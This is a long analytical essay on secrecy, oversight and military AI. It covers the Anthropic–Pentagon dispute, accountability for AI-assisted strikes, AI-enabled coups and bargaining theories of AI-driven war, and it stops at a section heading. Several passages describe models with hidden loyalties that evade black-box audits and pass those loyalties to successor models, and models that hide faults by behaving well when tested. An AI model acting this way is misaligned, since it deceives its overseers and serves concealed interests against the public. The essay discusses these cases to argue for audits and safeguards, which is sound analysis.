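The lawsuits were about whether the government could go further than ending its relationship with Anthropic. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, and Anthropic had offered to leave, so neither court had to decide who should set limits on military AI.

The best argument for the government is that limits on the use of force should come from people whom voters can remove. If every supplier writes its own rules, a commander using models from eight companies must follow eight sets of company rules, each open to interpretation by unelected executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private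 veto over lawful operations". The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are good, because another company might forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan in order to protect its large sales in China.

Anthropic's best argument is that the maker of a model knows more than its customers about how it fails. The maker can warn about those failures without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an engineer can warn that an aircraft part will crack under a certain load. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons well, at least until testing shows that the models have become reliable enough, but it is weaker for the limit on surveillance, where part of the concern is that the model would be effective.

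On surveillance, Anthropic has to argue that "lawful" is a weak limit. The executive branch interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and the law on bulk data is older than the technology. A company, like any citizen, can refuse to help with a use it thinks is wrong. But refusal protects the public very little when other companies will sign, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline.

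I think the government is right that a contract is a poor place to set these limits, and Anthropic is right that "all lawful purposes" leaves too much to the department that wants to use the model. Congress could meet both objections by writing the limits into a statute. Elected representatives would then choose the limits, which would bind every supplier equally, and a Secretary could not remove them by revising a directive.

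## The view that secrecy defeats democratic control

The case for secrecy depends on people with clearances checking what the public cannot see. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked on national security law at the White House and the State Department, doubts that they can do this well when the secret is an AI system. Other writers go further, some arguing that secret AI could help a few people take power, and others that a very powerful model is less safe if its developers build it in secret.

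### One black box inside another

Voters cannot read classified files, so they depend on what Deeks calls "secrecy surrogates", usually legislators, judges, government lawyers and inspectors, to read them on the public's behalf. These surrogates had trouble with this job before AI arrived. In a lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks said that members of Congress get most of their information from the executive branch they are checking, and that courts have to wait for someone to sue.

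AI adds the second box because the people who use a model, and often the people who built it, cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Deeks applies this to four things the public expects of officials: obeying the law, doing the job competently, answering for mistakes and giving reasons. AI makes an existing difficulty worse in each case. Officials have always been able to withhold their reasons on grounds of secrecy, but Deeks warned in Just Security that officials who rely on AI may not fully understand their own decisions.

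Deeks's argument does not assume bad intentions. Secrecy keeps the number of people involved small, and a small group can more easily talk itself into a mistake and hide it afterwards. In the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, one of her examples, the White House told Congress about an attack on two American destroyers that had not happened, and Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have given him much less authority if more people had known the truth.

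### Lawyers, legislators, inspectors and judges

Government lawyers are the earliest check because they usually see an operation before it happens. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from the book, Deeks predicts that they will struggle to find out what data a model was trained on, especially if a contractor trained it. An agency may have collected some of that data without a required warrant. Officials have had trouble understanding simpler technology. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misinformed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises the National Security Agency's surveillance tools, because it misunderstood how those tools worked.

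Deeks also expects power to shift from lawyers to engineers, who decide which outcomes a system should favour. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a building is a weapons store. Its engineers assign a cost a to missing a real store and a cost b to flagging a civilian building. The expected cost is lowest if the program flags a building whenever

p > b / (a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If the engineers treat missing a store as nine times worse than flagging a civilian building, the threshold falls to one tenth, and the program will flag some buildings that are almost 90% likely to be civilian. A military lawyer would have strong views about that threshold, but it may be in a settings file that no lawyer has seen.

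Legislators have to know that something happened before they can ask about it. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, lists what they may never learn: why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, whether it contributed to civilian deaths, or whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report. If the official account of a failed raid does not mention AI, a committee has no reason to ask about the software. Some members may not want to ask, since both parties tend to see AI as essential to competing with China.

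Inspectors general can demand secret files, but the files are of little use if nobody in their offices can interpret them. The National Security Commission on AI, a group of experts that Congress set up, interviewed numerous officials who would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commission was describing officials generally, but there is little reason to think inspectors' offices employ many more machine-learning engineers than the rest of government. Inspectors could turn to the Pentagon's own testers, but *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians.

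Judges rarely hear cases about military operations, and when they do, they usually defer to the executive. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), relatives of two Yemeni men sued over the American drone strike that killed them. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit because it thought judges should not second-guess the choice of target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately that congressional oversight, the supposed alternative, was "a joke". Judges have examined a military AI model in the Anthropic cases, but those reached court because a wealthy company was defending its business. A family in Yemen or Iran has a much harder time getting a judge to examine one.

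At a panel on the book in September 2025, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman raised a good objection. According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, he questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the sensitive techniques that intelligence agencies already use. After all, a judge cannot see inside the head of an officer who has a hunch about an informant. One answer is that a flaw in a widely used model can affect every command at once, whereas a bad hunch affects one informant. Lederman was also pessimistic about the human checks. He said that intelligence staff under President Trump had to "give the president the intel he wants or be fired", which makes it hard for government lawyers to object to anything.

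When an operation involves AI, these checks all depend on the same records of what the system did. If the agency did not keep those records, the checks will all fail, even though each is supposed to catch what the others miss.

### Tracing a mistaken strike

Suppose targeting software identifies a building as an ammunition store and recommends a strike, an officer approves it, and a missile kills 30 people in what turns out to be a clinic. Several mistakes could have caused this, and investigators would need different records to find each one.

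| Possible cause | Records that would reveal it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The database entry for the building was out of date | The entry, its date, and any later notes about the site in other systems | The intelligence agency that maintains the database |
| A vision model mislabelled the building | The exact image, the label and its score, the model's weights and its test results | The Pentagon; the developer for training data and some tests |
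| A language model misreported a document | The prompt, the passages that the search software retrieved, the answer and the model's version | The Pentagon and the contractor that runs the software |
| The screen concealed doubts about the target | What the officer saw, including any warnings | The Pentagon and the contractor that designed the screen |
| The officer approved the strike without checking | Time spent, files opened, warnings dismissed, legal advice | The command that ordered the strike |

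With complete records, investigators could run the same model on the same input to confirm that it recommends the clinic, then replace the old database entry with a correct one and run it again. They could not do this with a human analyst. Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so investigators would need to run each version many times. If the model recommended the clinic in 90 of 100 runs with the old entry and in only four of 100 with the new one, the entry would clearly be a large part of the cause.

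This is a strong reply to Deeks. People interviewed months after a decision may have forgotten the details or may be protecting a colleague. A log made at the time preserves the details, and investigators can find out which input changed a model's answer without understanding its internal workings. The reply works only if the agency logged everything relevant, stopped anyone from altering the log and kept the model's old weights. Even then, the log would not show why the officer trusted the recommendation.

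A log of the targeting software alone can also be misleading. The Decoder reported that investigators of the attack on the school at Minab blamed an analyst's missed note and unconnected systems. Maven's records might therefore have shown only a normal recommendation based on an apparently valid entry.

Even if the records exist, few people can demand them. A military investigator can get most of them but works within the chain of command. Investigators looking into Minab interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon had not released the results by July. CNN reported that it had also delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask about the attack, Air Force Times reported. The House members asked whether the military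 had used Maven to identify the school as a target, but they could not compel an answer by letter. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally decides whether it does.

As late as October, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, could say only that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If someone with his background has to guess, ordinary voters have little chance of working out what happened.

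The missing records also make it harder to tell who is to blame. The law of war requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and judges their decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the American military had clearly failed to take such precautions at Minab and that the attack was not "a blameless mistake". In the clinic example, an officer who dismissed three warnings would be judged very differently from one whose screen showed none. If the screen showed none, the fault may lie with whoever maintained the database, designed the screen or decided that the software was ready for use. Deeks calls this problem "double unaccountability" because secrecy hides which office acted, and the many people who build and run an AI system can each blame someone else.

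### Company secrets

An investigator with every necessary clearance may still not get all the records, because some belong to a company. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to vet the products it buys and monitor how well they work. A company that develops software at its own expense usually keeps most of the rights to it and licenses it to the government. In the clinic example, the Pentagon might hold the log of the officer's actions while the company holds the test results showing how often its model mistakes clinics for ammunition stores.

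The public can learn even less. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, does not apply to contractors, and people outside government generally cannot read the contracts. The military's inventories of its AI systems are also secret. Toh and Ayoub cite a report that unclassified spending covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023, but the public can learn little from budget items about which systems help to choose targets. They also found that technology executives were gaining influence over the rules for buying, testing and overseeing their own products.

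This layer is easier to remove than classification, because the Pentagon is a very large customer. It could refuse to buy targeting software unless the contract gives investigators the company's test results, its training records and the right to rerun old versions. It could also ask suppliers to accept some of the blame in advance, as Deeks mentions Volvo has done for accidents involving its self-driving cars. A defence contractor would probably resist making such a promise, as Palantir's denial of responsibility after Minab suggests.

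### Patel's objections

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's programme on liberty and national security, agrees with Deeks about the problem but doubts some of her remedies. Deeks wants Congress to require notices about risky uses of AI, modelled partly on the rules for covert action and for sending troops into combat. Those rules suit single acts. The White House, for example, must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. Patel points out that software supporting battlefield command may run continuously, without any obvious event to report.

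The war with Iran shows how serious this objection is. Maven's 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day. No committee could read a separate notice for each, and a committee would have learned almost nothing from a single notice that Maven was in use. Patel concludes that Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents require notice. Congress could, for example, require reports when a system gets a new model or a lower threshold for flagging targets, or when its error rate exceeds an agreed level. Committees would still need staff who could interpret the reports, and Patel doubts that they have enough.

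Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about how the military plans to use AI, and gives the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example. Patel fears that such statements could be boilerplate. She notes that the directive requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the word or specifying who would be held accountable if an autonomous weapon violated the laws of war.

Patel considers the surveillance court a better model. Congress required the executive to review the court's most significant opinions for release, and the public has learned from the published versions, though partly blacked out, how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. She suggested treating the inventories of high-impact AI required by President Biden's 2024 memorandum in a similar way. Trump has since rescinded that memorandum, so Congress would now have to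 create the inventories as well as order their release.

They also disagreed about whether technology companies could restrain the government. Deeks hoped they could, because the government needs their products. Patel thought this unlikely of firms that promote military AI and warn that regulation will slow innovation. By the September panel, Deeks had become more pessimistic about the companies too.

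Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since provided some evidence for both sides. The lawsuits made public much about how the Pentagon uses commercial models, but the Pentagon soon replaced Claude with other companies' models. On the whole this supports Patel, because a company that exposes a disagreement still cannot stop a government that has other suppliers.

### When a leader needs fewer people

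Besides letting mistakes go uncaught, secret AI could help a leader who means to abuse power. At the September panel, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that a president could use AI to monitor whether staff across the executive branch were following presidential priorities, and could act much faster than Congress or the courts can react.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and enough refusals can defeat a coup. In August 1991, for instance, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Suppose a plot needs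 n people, and each of them independently refuses or reports it with probability r. The chance that everyone goes along is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6% chance of holding together, while one that needs ten has about a 60% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters choose people they trust. But if AI could fly the drones, read the intercepted messages and do the office work, a leader would need far fewer people, so far fewer could refuse.

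Exclusive access would make a coup easier still. A head of state or company executive might control a model far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan strategy, break into networks or design weapons. Courts and opposition parties would have only weaker models to help them respond. Secrecy protects this advantage because people can't demand access to a model they don't know exists.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about hidden loyalties, where a model appears to serve its users normally but covertly advances the interests of a person or group who arranged this during its training. An army might test the model, find nothing wrong and install it widely. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports narrow hidden loyalties in small models. Tests from the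 outside mostly missed them, but checks of the training data found them.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that more sophisticated loyalties were still out of reach in mid-2026. They thought models lacked the awareness and independence to keep scheming for someone across many situations, but might soon acquire both. They also considered every defence underdeveloped. The defences they recommend include auditable records of training data and logs that nobody can secretly alter. According to Deeks, government lawyers already struggle to get this kind of information about a contractor's model.

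One reply to the coup argument is that insiders with clearances can still refuse to take part or report what they see. Within two weeks of the Minab attack, for example, The Washington Post had spoken to more than a dozen people for an article about it, including some familiar with the use of AI in the war, according to a reprint in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Maven also has more than 100,000 users, too many to keep a conspiracy secret. But the Post's sources were discussing an attack that was already public. Someone in an unacknowledged program with 30 staff would have few colleagues to consult and could go to prison for telling a reporter. The reply also gets weaker as AI takes over insiders' work.

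The coup argument is weak as a description of the present, because armed forces still need large numbers of people and there is no public evidence that any leader controls a frontier model far ahead of everyone else's. It is stronger as a reason to take precautions before that changes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and independent experts to audit models for hidden loyalties. They also favour spreading access to powerful AI among several institutions, so that no single leader controls it.

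In the United States, training models to refuse may now be legally risky for suppliers, given the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic and the clause on blocking systems in Memorandum 11. A government that asks only for "all lawful uses" ought to accept a refusal to help with an illegal seizure of power, but neither the ruling nor the memorandum gives suppliers much assurance that it will.

### Too few people to check

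Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, thinks secrecy would also make a very advanced model itself more dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that AI companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, rivals racing to catch up and being shut down.

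During that time, by his estimate, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the model was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this to the secret Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and a few colleagues calculated that it would not. He expects similar arguments about AGI, with much less reliable calculations, because nobody has a theory that predicts what goals a model will acquire in training.

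Kokotajlo is less worried about faults in a model that are easy to notice and fix than about faults that lead the model to hide them, for example by behaving well whenever someone tests it. If such a model is more capable than its testers and has access to important systems, a single hidden fault could be catastrophic. A whistleblower might not help, because Kokotajlo thinks a president who already supports the project will first think "Traitor!" about anyone who exposes it.

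His remedy is to let many more people look. He suggests that companies publish what their best internal models can do, explain why they consider them safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. If each reviewer has a probability q of finding a serious fault, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each reviewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a fault, 50 reviewers have about a 5% chance and 10,000 are almost certain to find it. This overstates the benefit of adding reviewers, because researchers who use the same methods will miss the same faults, and a model that can fool 50 of them may fool the rest. Kokotajlo also concedes that the same few people would still make the final decisions. However, they would find it harder to ignore a warning that thousands of experts had read.

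The obvious objection is that openness makes theft easier. Kokotajlo's proposal would not directly give a rival the model, because he would keep the weights secret. He used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race anyway and that China will learn of any American project through spying. He argues that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, which is nearly right, although Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944.

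The Soviet example shows that secrecy can keep out overseers better than it keeps out spies. Openness still has risks, since publication would have given every government information that Moscow needed well-placed agents to get. Monitored access is risky too. Rivals among the 10,000 researchers could use the model's answers to train a copycat, and if the model is good at breaking into networks, anyone with access could use it for that. Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests a compromise, in which a developer announces a model and its dangers but lets only selected users try it.

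Kokotajlo's proposal works best for a general model before it reaches a classified network, when thousands of people can test it without seeing any secrets. Once an agency has trained it further on secret files, outside researchers cannot test the new version without risking a leak. A team with clearances could test it, as long as the team did not answer to the people running the project. Such a team would be much smaller than Kokotajlo wants, but even 50 independent reviewers would be better than having the project's staff check their own work.

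## The view that hidden capability makes war more likely

Even when overseers at home understand a secret system, foreign governments have to guess what it can do. Some writers think this guessing could lead to war. Their reasoning comes from a branch of political science that treats war as a failure of bargaining, and most of it predates current worries about AI.

### Why secrets get in the way of bargains

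Political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a puzzle. War is expensive, so whatever settlement a war would produce, both sides would do better to agree on it beforehand and skip the fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each of them 0.2. Then each expects

0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

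from fighting, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.3. That leaves plenty of room for a deal, so a theory of war has to explain why the two sides sometimes miss it.

One of Fearon's answers is private information. Suppose one of the states has secretly built an AI system that can blind the other's air defences, which raises its chance of winning to 95%. It expects 0.75 from a war and will not settle for less. The other state still thinks the odds are even and will not accept less than 0.3. The demands add up to 1.05, so no split satisfies both, and they fight. Yet a split of 0.8 and 0.2 would have left both better off than the war.

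The stronger state could announce its advantage, but its rival would probably not believe it, because a state without any such system would also have reason to make the same claim. A demonstration might be convincing, but it could also ruin the weapon. If the system works by exploiting a flaw in the rival's radar software, the rival would learn from the demonstration what to repair. The need for secrecy may therefore help explain why wars happen, since the details a state most needs to hide may be the ones that would persuade its rival to back down.

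Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own largely untested army had improved. They had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government refused because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not correct that mistake by announcing that its army was good, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined it. The case fits the theory well, although Fearon admitted that nobody had yet worked out the formal logic of hiding capabilities and called the explanation only plausible.

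The disagreement has to be large to cause a war this way. In the example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.45. That is 0.45 above 1, only just more than the 0.4 they would together lose by fighting. Between nuclear powers the losses would be far greater, so hidden strength alone is a weak reason for either to choose all-out war. It could more easily cause a miscalculation in a smaller confrontation, where each side thinks the other will give way.

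A secret capability that works only once also rewards whoever strikes first. Fearon shows that if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, any peaceful settlement will tempt at least one side to attack. He doubted that this had often happened, even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thought such an advantage more often leaves less room for a deal and makes other disputes harder to settle.

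### A promise nobody can enforce

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concluded that private information cannot be the whole explanation for war, and developed another of Fearon's ideas, the commitment problem. If ignorance caused most wars, states should become less likely to fight as they learn more about each other. Powell pointed out that Britain became more likely to fight as it learned more about Germany in the 1930s. British officials were at first unsure what Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became more certain that they could not accept it, and they went to war.

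Suppose both states know all the facts, and one of them will soon be much stronger. Either could secure 0.3 by fighting now, as before. After the shift, the rising state could secure 0.9. It does not want a war while it is still weak, so it promises to keep an even split forever. But once it is strong, no court or police force can hold it to that promise. The other state expects to end up with 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 it could get from a war today, so it attacks. This is a preventive war, one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later.

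Powell derived a general condition for this. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, it simplifies to

m₁′ − m₁ > 1 − (m₁ + m₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are what the rising state and its rival could each secure by fighting now, and m₁′ is what the rising state could secure after the shift. The left side is the size of the shift, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting, which is all they have to bargain with. In the example the shift is 0.6 and the saving is 0.4, so bargaining fails. Even if the rising state gave its rival the whole prize for a year, that would not make up for the rival's losses in the many years that follow. If the shift had been only 0.3, the rising state could have offered its rival enough to prevent a war.

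Some people worry about advanced AI because they expect the change it brings to be large and fast. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this belief the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI will eventually do most AI research itself, so a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then use this lead to build weapons that can easily disarm everyone else. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. The doctrine also assumes that people will keep control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task), though many other experts doubt this.

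*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war before anyone builds it, mostly because of the commitment problem. The argument only requires a rival to believe that a decisive advantage is coming, even though there are good reasons to think one is unlikely.

### Arming in secret

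In Powell's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observed in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a government chooses to start, so secrecy matters.

If everyone can see such a programme, there should be no war. In the running example, the rival would attack a visible programme, because it would get 0.3 from a war and only 0.1 if the programme succeeded. The other state knows this and prefers the 0.5 it has in peace to the 0.3 it would get from a war, so it never starts the programme.

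If the programme can be hidden, this reasoning no longer holds. A state that expects to escape notice is tempted to build the weapon and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. But if the rival always attacked, the state would have no reason to build the weapon, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. Each side could exploit any fixed policy the other adopted. As a result, some states will arm without being attacked, and others may be attacked over a programme they never had.

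How sure would the rival have to be? Let q be the probability it gives to a secret programme that will succeed. If it keeps the peace, it gets 0.1 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise. War now gives it 0.3, after costs. It attacks if

0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) < 0.3,

which is true when q is greater than 0.5. The answer depends heavily on how bad the war would be. If war would leave the rival with only 0.2, it has to be more than 75% sure. If it expects a quick, cheap war worth 0.4, a suspicion just above 25% is enough.

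The example leaves out a lot, and most of it makes war less likely. The most important omission is nuclear retaliation. If a war would leave the rival with less than 0.1, the rival will not attack even if it is certain that the programme exists. The example also assumes that a war would stop the programme, but an attacker that is unsure whether a programme exists probably does not know where it is. And q combines doubt about whether the programme exists with doubt about whether it will succeed. A rival that is 80% sure of a programme but gives it only an even chance of success has a q of 0.4, below the threshold.

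The example lets each side choose only between peace and war. In reality, the rival could spy, sabotage the programme or start its own, and the suspected state could offer the rival a concession. When q is 0.6, the rival expects 0.26 from peace, so an immediate concession worth a little over 0.04 would prevent the attack. If the suspected state could take the concession back once its programme succeeded, it would have to offer more than 0.1. The example also keeps q fixed, whereas a real rival would revise it as evidence came in.

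Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein's government had largely given up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, but it had spent years obstructing inspectors, partly because it feared that what they learned about Iraq's conventional forces would reach its enemies. American officials took the concealment as a sign of guilt. Historians still disagree about how much the weapons mattered to President Bush's decision, so Iraq is an imperfect test of the model, but it does show that a state that hides things for defensive reasons can look as though it is arming.

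But Iraq could not threaten to destroy the United States, so the model is much less informative about two states that can destroy each other. Models of this kind also usually assume that states know how power will shift, as *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out. When states have to estimate the shift from past and present strength, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This point applies especially to AI, because nobody has a reliable way to infer military power from an AI model's test scores.

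### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of a preventive attack can also keep the peace, as it does in Debs and Monteiro's account when programmes are visible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a proposal on such a threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable a threatening project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, a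 crash American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would typically end in extreme escalation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could begin quietly with cyberattacks, then escalate to corrupting a rival's models and finally to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. If the threat is believable, nobody may need to carry it out, because states will avoid provocative projects on their own. The paper suggests that the world may end up in this situation by default, provided sabotage is easy enough.

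It also has to be possible to find the projects. Go back to the running example, and suppose that a successful secret project would raise a state's share from 0.5 to 0.9 and cost 0.05 to run. If the rival discovers the project and disables it, the state loses only the money. With r as the chance of discovery, the project is worth trying whenever

0.4 × (1 − r) > 0.05,

which is true unless r is above 87.5%. Sabotage alone therefore deters very little unless rivals find nearly everything. If discovery also brought a punishment worth 0.2, the required chance would fall to about 58%, but a punishment that severe starts to look like a war.

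A government could hide a project this large in a known data centre, next to ordinary commercial work, even if, as supporters can argue, the chips and power it needs would be hard to conceal. A rival might then strike the wrong site, or treat every large data centre as a possible target. The threat of sabotage also gives each government a new reason to bury and scatter its projects, which makes them harder to see and weakens the deterrent.

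Other objections would hold even if every project were visible. A state might cross a rival's red line without knowing where it was, because no event as unmistakable as a Cold War missile launch marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Sabotage may delay a project by only a few months if the developer has copies of the weights elsewhere. And a government that bombs a data centre in a nuclear-armed country risks starting the war it was trying to avoid.

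Experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Burdette and colleagues described six ways AI could cause the next big war and argued that it probably won't. In a separate article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether a state could set out to earn that trust.

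### Promising restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* is the most developed attempt to show how the United States could earn trust. Patell and Guest, who work at the research institutes GovAI and IAPS, use "trampling" to mean using overwhelming AI to threaten another country's survival. Restraint means deciding not to trample anyone, even with AI that would make it easy. They recommend restraint because it would benefit the United States, which would suffer badly in a preventive war even if it won.

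Their argument covers private companies as well as government programmes, because foreign governments may see little difference between the two. They cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A rival that thinks this way might count every unreleased commercial model as part of a secret arsenal.

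The United States probably can't reassure a rival completely, but it may not need to. To justify a preventive war, the rival would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample the rival. If the rival thought each had a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, far below the 50% threshold in the worked example. The United States would then only have to keep the rival's fear from growing too much.

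Peaceful statements alone do little to reassure a rival, because an aggressive government would make the same ones as a restrained government. Diplomats call such statements cheap talk. Theorists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would be unwilling to take. These can work in ordinary crises, as when a country shows that it cares about a dispute by mobilising its army at great expense.

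Restraint is harder to signal. Suppose the United States made an expensive gesture, such as scrapping a class of missiles. An aggressive American government would willingly do the same, since it would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack. It would survive long enough to dominate everyone. Patell and Guest prove that, in their model, no such gesture can distinguish the two kinds of government. The same is true of expenses that continue for years, such as maintaining a joint inspection office, if the government has to pay them however it behaves.

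A cost that depends on later behaviour has a better chance. A president could make a public promise and lose reputation by breaking it, which theorists call tying hands. In the model this works when

m ≥ V_D,

where m is the cost of breaking the promise and V_D is what an aggressive state would gain from domination. The rival does not learn from this which kind of government it faces, because both kinds would make the promise. It can relax only because breaking the promise would not pay.

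For AI, V_D could be enormous, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage would hardly need their cooperation.

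Leaders also change, which is the type shift problem. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage. A rival that believes today's promises completely will still hold back only if

p ≤ c / V_B,

where c is what war now would cost it and V_B is what it would lose by being trampled. With the numbers used above, measured from the peaceful share of 0.5, c is 0.2 and V_B is 0.4, so the limit is again 0.5. The doubt here is about what the United States will want, whereas in the earlier example it was about whether a programme existed. If each presidential election had a 20% chance of bringing in an aggressive government that then stayed in power, the risk would be about 49% after three elections and 59% after four.

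President Trump rescinded President Biden's rule on AI and nuclear launch decisions less than two years after Biden issued it, so a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on the next American rule lasting longer.

### Making domination harder

Patell and Guest also consider ways to make trampling impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. The United States could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or that refuses to use them. But refusals are unreliable and easy to train away. A research model that looks harmless might invent a weapon that works without the model, or help build a successor with no limits. Rivals would also have to believe that the United States had no other, secret system.

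Hardware might eventually help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can enforce agreed rules or prove how the chip has been used. Two rival blocs that distrust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Patell and Guest warn that the technology could take several years to develop.

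For the near term, they suggest a package of modest measures and expect none to be enough alone. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Regular diplomacy could show rivals that American aims had not changed, which would help a little with the type shift problem.

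Congress could also strengthen its control over starting wars, but the law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems could fall outside this definition because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest would also tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president withhold information about some operations from most members of the intelligence committees. In principle, the president can do this indefinitely by continuing to certify that the circumstances are extraordinary.

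Patell and Guest's most ambitious ideas would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if it attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that shut down important military data centres after an American first strike. An enemy might fool the sensors these systems rely on, and the United States might build other weapons without the restrictions. Patell and Guest accept that no American government would agree to such limits today.

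### Banning waived programs

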